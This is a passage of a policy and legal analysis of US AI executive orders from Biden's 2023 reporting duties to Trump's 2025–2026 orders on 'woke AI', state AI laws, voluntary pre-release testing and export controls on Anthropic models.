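A similar argument had recently succeeded against the Environmental Protection Agency, which had tried to impose cybersecurity requirements on water systems by reinterpreting an older law that barely addressed the subject. Iowa and other states sued, and Baker called the agency's effort legally questionable. When the agency gave up in October 2023, he predicted that water systems would not become more secure without new legislation. A week before Baker discussed the Republican plan, his guest Adam Hickey predicted that the Supreme Court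 would soon make it harder for agencies to stretch old laws to cover new problems.

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the government require manufacturers to fill its orders first, and Title III lets it spend money to expand industries that defence depends on. Neither title fits the executive order's reporting duties, because Biden was not buying AI models or paying companies to make more of them. The executive order cited the act without naming a section, but the more likely basis is section 705, which lets the president require reports and inspect records to administer the act and to gather information on whether American industry can support national defence.

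Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, made the most detailed case against the order when he testified to a House subcommittee on 21 March 2024. In his written testimony, *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (Chilson, 2024), he accepted that the president could tell agencies how to use AI themselves and ask them to gather information or apply their existing powers, but he objected to the duties that section 4.2 placed on private companies.

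Chilson's main argument was that the order did not serve the usual purpose of section 705, which is to find out where industry lacks capacity so that the government can decide how to spend Title III money. He said the order was not meant to expand AI production and might discourage it by adding obligations for the largest models. Companies with no government contracts would have to keep handing over confidential information about products they were making for ordinary customers, with no end date. Chilson also argued that the Constitution leaves lawmaking to Congress, which had 78 AI bills before it. Finally, he called the act an emergency power and denied that there was an emergency. He saw no shortage of AI, since the United States led the world in it and the order itself described the technology as advancing rapidly.

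The argument from emergency is the least convincing of these. Section 705 does not require the president to declare an emergency, and the Commerce Department already had regulations for industry surveys. The section also applies to companies that do not sell to the government. Chilson's point about purpose is much harder to answer, because the act protects American industry's ability to supply what defence needs, and the risk of someone using a chatbot to make a weapon has little to do with supply.

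The subcommittee's chair, Nancy Mace, agreed with him. She said that Congress had "wisely" declined to let the administration regulate AI differently from other technologies, according to the transcript published by the US House of Representatives. The Washington Times (2024) reported the same day that her colleagues were divided over whether the order was an abuse of power.

### The reporting rule that Commerce proposed

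Commerce set out its legal basis in September 2024, when it proposed a permanent reporting rule. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development of Advanced* (2024) traces the rule to the order's instruction that the department use its powers under the act. Companies would have to notify the government every quarter if they were training models or acquiring computing clusters above set thresholds. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) adds that covered companies with nothing to report in a quarter would have to confirm that.

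In *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed to amend existing regulations on surveys of the industrial base. By using this legal form, it treated AI developers as part of the industry on which defence depends, much as it might treat makers of engines or chips. The bureau argued that the government needed the developers' reports to make sure that AI systems were reliable, could withstand cyberattacks and were at limited risk of misuse by foreign adversaries or others, all of which it considered essential to national defence.

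The defence is strongest for reliability and security. An army that relies on an AI model has an interest in whether the model works and whether an enemy can steal or sabotage it, which are both matters of the quality of a supply. The defence is weaker for misuse by private users, where Chilson's objection is strongest. Ordering a company to create information also differs from asking for information it already has. Twenty state attorneys general, whom Chilson quoted, read the order as requiring companies to conduct tests as well as report them. The order's interim duty to report tests already run looks like ordinary information-gathering, but a duty to run new tests to a federal standard would have been harder to base on section 705.

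A court would probably have given Commerce little deference in interpreting the act. Days after Biden signed the order, the GW Regulatory Studies Center warned in *Structural Challenges Loom for Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the order drew on "the outer bounds of existing statutory authorities". The centre cited the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. It also expected the Supreme Court to weaken *Chevron*, the 1984 precedent that told judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024, three months before Commerce proposed its rule. The government could still have argued that requiring quarterly reports from a handful of companies was not a major question, because it stopped nobody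 from building or selling anything.

The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the proposed rule because the reports would show the government how safe American AI was, but it urged Congress to authorize them explicitly. Congress did not do so, and Commerce had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025. By then, no court had ruled on whether the act authorized the reporting requirements. That month, in *Executive Orders on AI*, Mehra (2025) addressed how a president could lawfully apply the act to AI, a question the revocation left unresolved.

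## The 2025 revocation and what replaced the order

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, in an order that also cancelled many of Biden's other directives. He left in place two orders that Biden had signed earlier that month, on data centres and cybersecurity. *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that agencies had by then reported meeting their goals under the AI order, apart from a few 2025 deadlines. Much of the order's work therefore already existed as guidance, reports and appointments, which remained after the revocation.

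On 23 January 2025, Trump issued an order whose stated goal, as the Council on Foreign Relations quotes it, was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". According to National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order’s Revocation Remains Uncertain*, he told his advisers to "identify any actions taken pursuant to Executive Order 14110" that might conflict with the new policy or obstruct it. Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions.

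Under Biden's order, OMB had issued guidance on how agencies use AI and, in October 2024, on how they buy it. It replaced both sets in April 2025. The new guidance kept the chief AI officers and a list of minimum practices for high-impact uses, but dropped the instruction to mitigate algorithmic discrimination. NIST's risk framework, the other main source of the practices in section 10.1, also survived, although in July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to diversity, equity and inclusion. The revocation affected the reporting duty most, because Commerce had not finished its permanent rule and was no longer instructed to write one. The proposed cloud rule lost only part of its basis, since it also carried out a 2021 order on foreign hacking that Trump had signed.

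Baker is not known to have commented on the revocation. He had ended regular news commentary on his podcast, The Cyberlaw Podcast, in April 2024. He returned in May 2025 for a single episode, *The Digital Fourth Amendment with Orin Kerr*, and spent it debating a book about police searches of digital data. Any account of what he might have thought of the policies that followed has to rely on his earlier arguments.

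### Disparate impact and "woke AI"

Three orders that Trump signed in 2025 share premises with Baker's argument that correcting AI bias leads to quotas. The first, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), signed on 23 April, targeted disparate-impact liability in general and told agencies to give its enforcement a low priority. Agencies also had to reassess pending investigations, lawsuits and settlements that relied on the doctrine, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025). The Attorney General had to repeal or amend every Title VI regulation that provided for such liability.

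Title VI bans racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, including those at almost every university. The Supreme Court held in 2001 that private plaintiffs cannot sue under its disparate-impact regulations, so only the government can enforce them. Repealing those regulations would remove much of the legal pressure on the admissions system in Baker's Ivy League example. Employers would gain less, because rejected applicants can still sue under the employment statute even if federal agencies stop pursuing such cases. A president cannot use an order to remove the fear of lawsuits that Baker blamed for quotas.

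The second order, signed on 23 July 2025, is closer to something Baker had proposed. At the webinar in July 2023, he suggested that states such as Florida and Texas should buy AI only from vendors who certified that no one had used protected classifications to adjust the outcome at any stage of development. He reasoned that companies had built in quotas so that they could claim to be free of bias, and that customers could apply the same kind of pressure in the opposite direction. William Jacobson, the Cornell law professor who founded Legal Insurrection, wanted a senior company official to sign such a statement under penalty of perjury, though he conceded that this would not stop the practice altogether.

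Trump also used the government's purchasing power. The Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) criticises a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in images, much as Baker had criticised Gemini. According to ETO AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), the large language models that agencies buy must be truth-seeking, and their developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in their outputs. The order makes exceptions for national-security systems. It does not regulate private sales, and its text, quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), urges the government to be cautious about regulating how privately sold models work.

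Baker's certificate would have covered any AI a state bought, but the federal order covers only language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. A stealth quota is more likely to appear in software that scores job applicants or borrowers, which the order does not cover unless it is a language model.

Baker also wanted a factual statement about how a vendor had built its product, which the vendor could make from its own records, while Trump's order sets standards for the product itself, and people will disagree about whether a given answer is ideological. But the words "at no stage" in Baker's certificate, read literally, might disqualify a face-recognition company that had used race labels to find and fix its errors on darker skin, a correction Baker approved of.

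Both schemes also depend on vendors wanting government business enough to change what they build. Baker was confident of this when he spoke about Florida and Texas in July 2023, but three months later he doubted that federal purchasing rules would have much effect. He did not reconcile the two positions. They may be compatible, since a certificate is cheaper to provide than a programme of tests and monitoring, and a vendor might sign one even for a modest customer.

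Critics answered that the July 2025 order imposes a political test while claiming to remove one. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* (2025) objects that "ideological bias" has no clear legal meaning, so developers must guess what will satisfy the government, and that the burden falls hardest on small firms. It asks whether a developer trying to reduce discrimination in hiring or lending software would now be too "woke" for a federal contract. As a warning, it describes letters in which Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, accused Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta's chatbots of bias because they had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism.

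Bailey was a state official and did not act under the federal order, so his letters illustrate the danger but don't show that federal buyers behave this way. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein was milder in an article excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order*, judging the order likely constitutional and its principles reasonable "if imperfectly articulated". The complaint about vagueness is still a good one, but it has much less force against Baker's version, because it is usually possible to determine whether a developer used race to adjust a result.

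### The order against state AI laws

In December 2025 Trump signed a third order, against state regulation of AI. It singled out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, saying the law "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid different effects on protected groups. Baker had made nearly the same complaint about federal proposals. At the 2023 webinar he extended it to the states and cities then writing rules against biased algorithms, saying that preventing bias in this field was "almost always going to be code for imposing stealth quotas".

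According to *How Trump's AI Executive Order Gets It Wrong on Civil Rights* (Frazier, 2025), the order addressed this complaint by directing the Secretary of Commerce to identify state laws that require models to alter "truthful outputs". It also directed the Federal Trade Commission to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides such laws. Leah Frazier, a civil-rights lawyer who used to work at the commission, replied that Colorado's act does not require anyone to alter outputs. It requires developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against discrimination, disclose information about risks and testing, and let people appeal to a human. She also argued that a prediction is neither true nor false when a system makes it, because nobody can yet know whether a tenant labelled a high risk will default.

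Frazier is right about what the Colorado act requires, but Baker's argument does not depend on an explicit requirement. He thought vague duties and the fear of liability were enough to make developers adjust their results. Frazier's point about predictions is also weaker than she suggests. Although a single risk score cannot be checked on the day it is produced, comparing a thousand scores with outcomes a year later would reveal an adjustment that had made them less accurate.

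The order's weakest step is treating inaccuracy as deception. Under the commission's own policy, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material. A company that discloses how it adjusts its model does not mislead anyone. The theory would apply better to Baker's stealth quota, but there the vendor would deceive by staying silent, and state laws that require disclosure make that harder.

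The Justice Department has also intervened in a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against the Colorado law, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

### Voluntary testing and the Anthropic directive

For more than a year after the revocation, Trump did not replace section 4.2 with another general testing scheme. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. The White House then drafted an order under which developers would voluntarily give the government 90 days to test such models before release. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Tews (2026), in *Can Cybersecurity Policy Keep Up with AI?*, that many people considered 90 days an eternity in AI. Neil Chilson, who had testified against Biden's reporting duty, pointed out that companies had released about six models in one recent 90-day period.

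The order Trump signed on 2 June 2026 cut the period for government access before release to 30 days. Section 3 of the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models. The director of the NSA, Baker's old agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom they choose together with the government. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance.

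The 2026 process measures only hacking ability, against a secret standard, whereas Biden's order published its computing thresholds and also required tests for biological weapons and self-replication. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that models will go unreviewed if major developers decline to take part or if officials define the covered category too narrowly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges who meets it, with no outside expert to catch its mistakes.

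The framework itself was also kept secret. On 3 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials had met their deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen it. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that they still had not disclosed either.

By then the government had shown it was willing to use compulsion. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce sent Anthropic a letter about two models, Mythos and Fable. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company now needed a licence to transfer either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that Anthropic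 disabled access to both. Commerce withdrew the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*.

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners during those 18 days and said it had limited the launch at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, whose 2023 proposal for a licensing agency Baker had mocked, called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

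Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concluded that these steps together amount to a licensing system. His article for the center, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, calls Biden's requirements small by comparison, and he returned to the argument at Lawfare in October. He has good evidence that OpenAI changed a launch because officials asked it to. His claim that the company complied because it feared being treated like Anthropic is plausible, but rests mainly on the timing. Both episodes came before the framework was finished, so they are better evidence of the administration's habits than of the framework's terms. Trump had already said, when he signed the order against state laws, that AI companies needed a central source of approval, according to *A Critical Look at Trump's AI Executive Order* (Hendrix, 2025).

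Baker's accusation that Biden was jawboning fits the events of June 2026 better than it fits section 4.2 of the 2023 order, which at least imposed its duties openly.

### Whether the new arrangement has firmer legal support

In principle, the voluntary framework avoids the dispute over the Defense Production Act, because a president needs no statute to ask a company for early access to its product. The June order cites no particular statute. But the framework avoids the dispute only while companies are free to refuse. If they take part because they expect punishment, the arrangement's legality depends on whether that punishment is lawful. So far, the punishment has been export controls.

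Export-control law clearly allows Commerce to demand licences, whereas the Defense Production Act's provision on industry surveys did not. It is unclear whether letting someone use a model counts as an export. Under Commerce's rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner can be an export even inside the United States. But a person who asks Claude a question receives an answer, not the model. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out that the letter targeted the models themselves rather than their outputs, and that Commerce had previously said that potential access is not a release. Commerce might have done better to add the models to its list of controlled items. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) likewise describes the use of the law as unprecedented.

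The letter therefore looks more legally vulnerable than the 2023 reporting duty. Both stretched an old statute, but Biden's order required companies to report information, while the letter led a company to withdraw two products, and judges tend to want clearer authority for heavier burdens. The letter may still be harder to challenge in practice, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary judicial review of agency action, and the letter was in effect only briefly, which left little time for a lawsuit.

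Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October that the White House had still not released the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing them with foreign governments. Members of Congress have introduced bills on frontier AI, including a Frontier Act and an AI Kill Switch Act. On 2 December, Arnold and Amdur (2026) still urged Congress to act decisively itself rather than leave the matter to the states, in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*.
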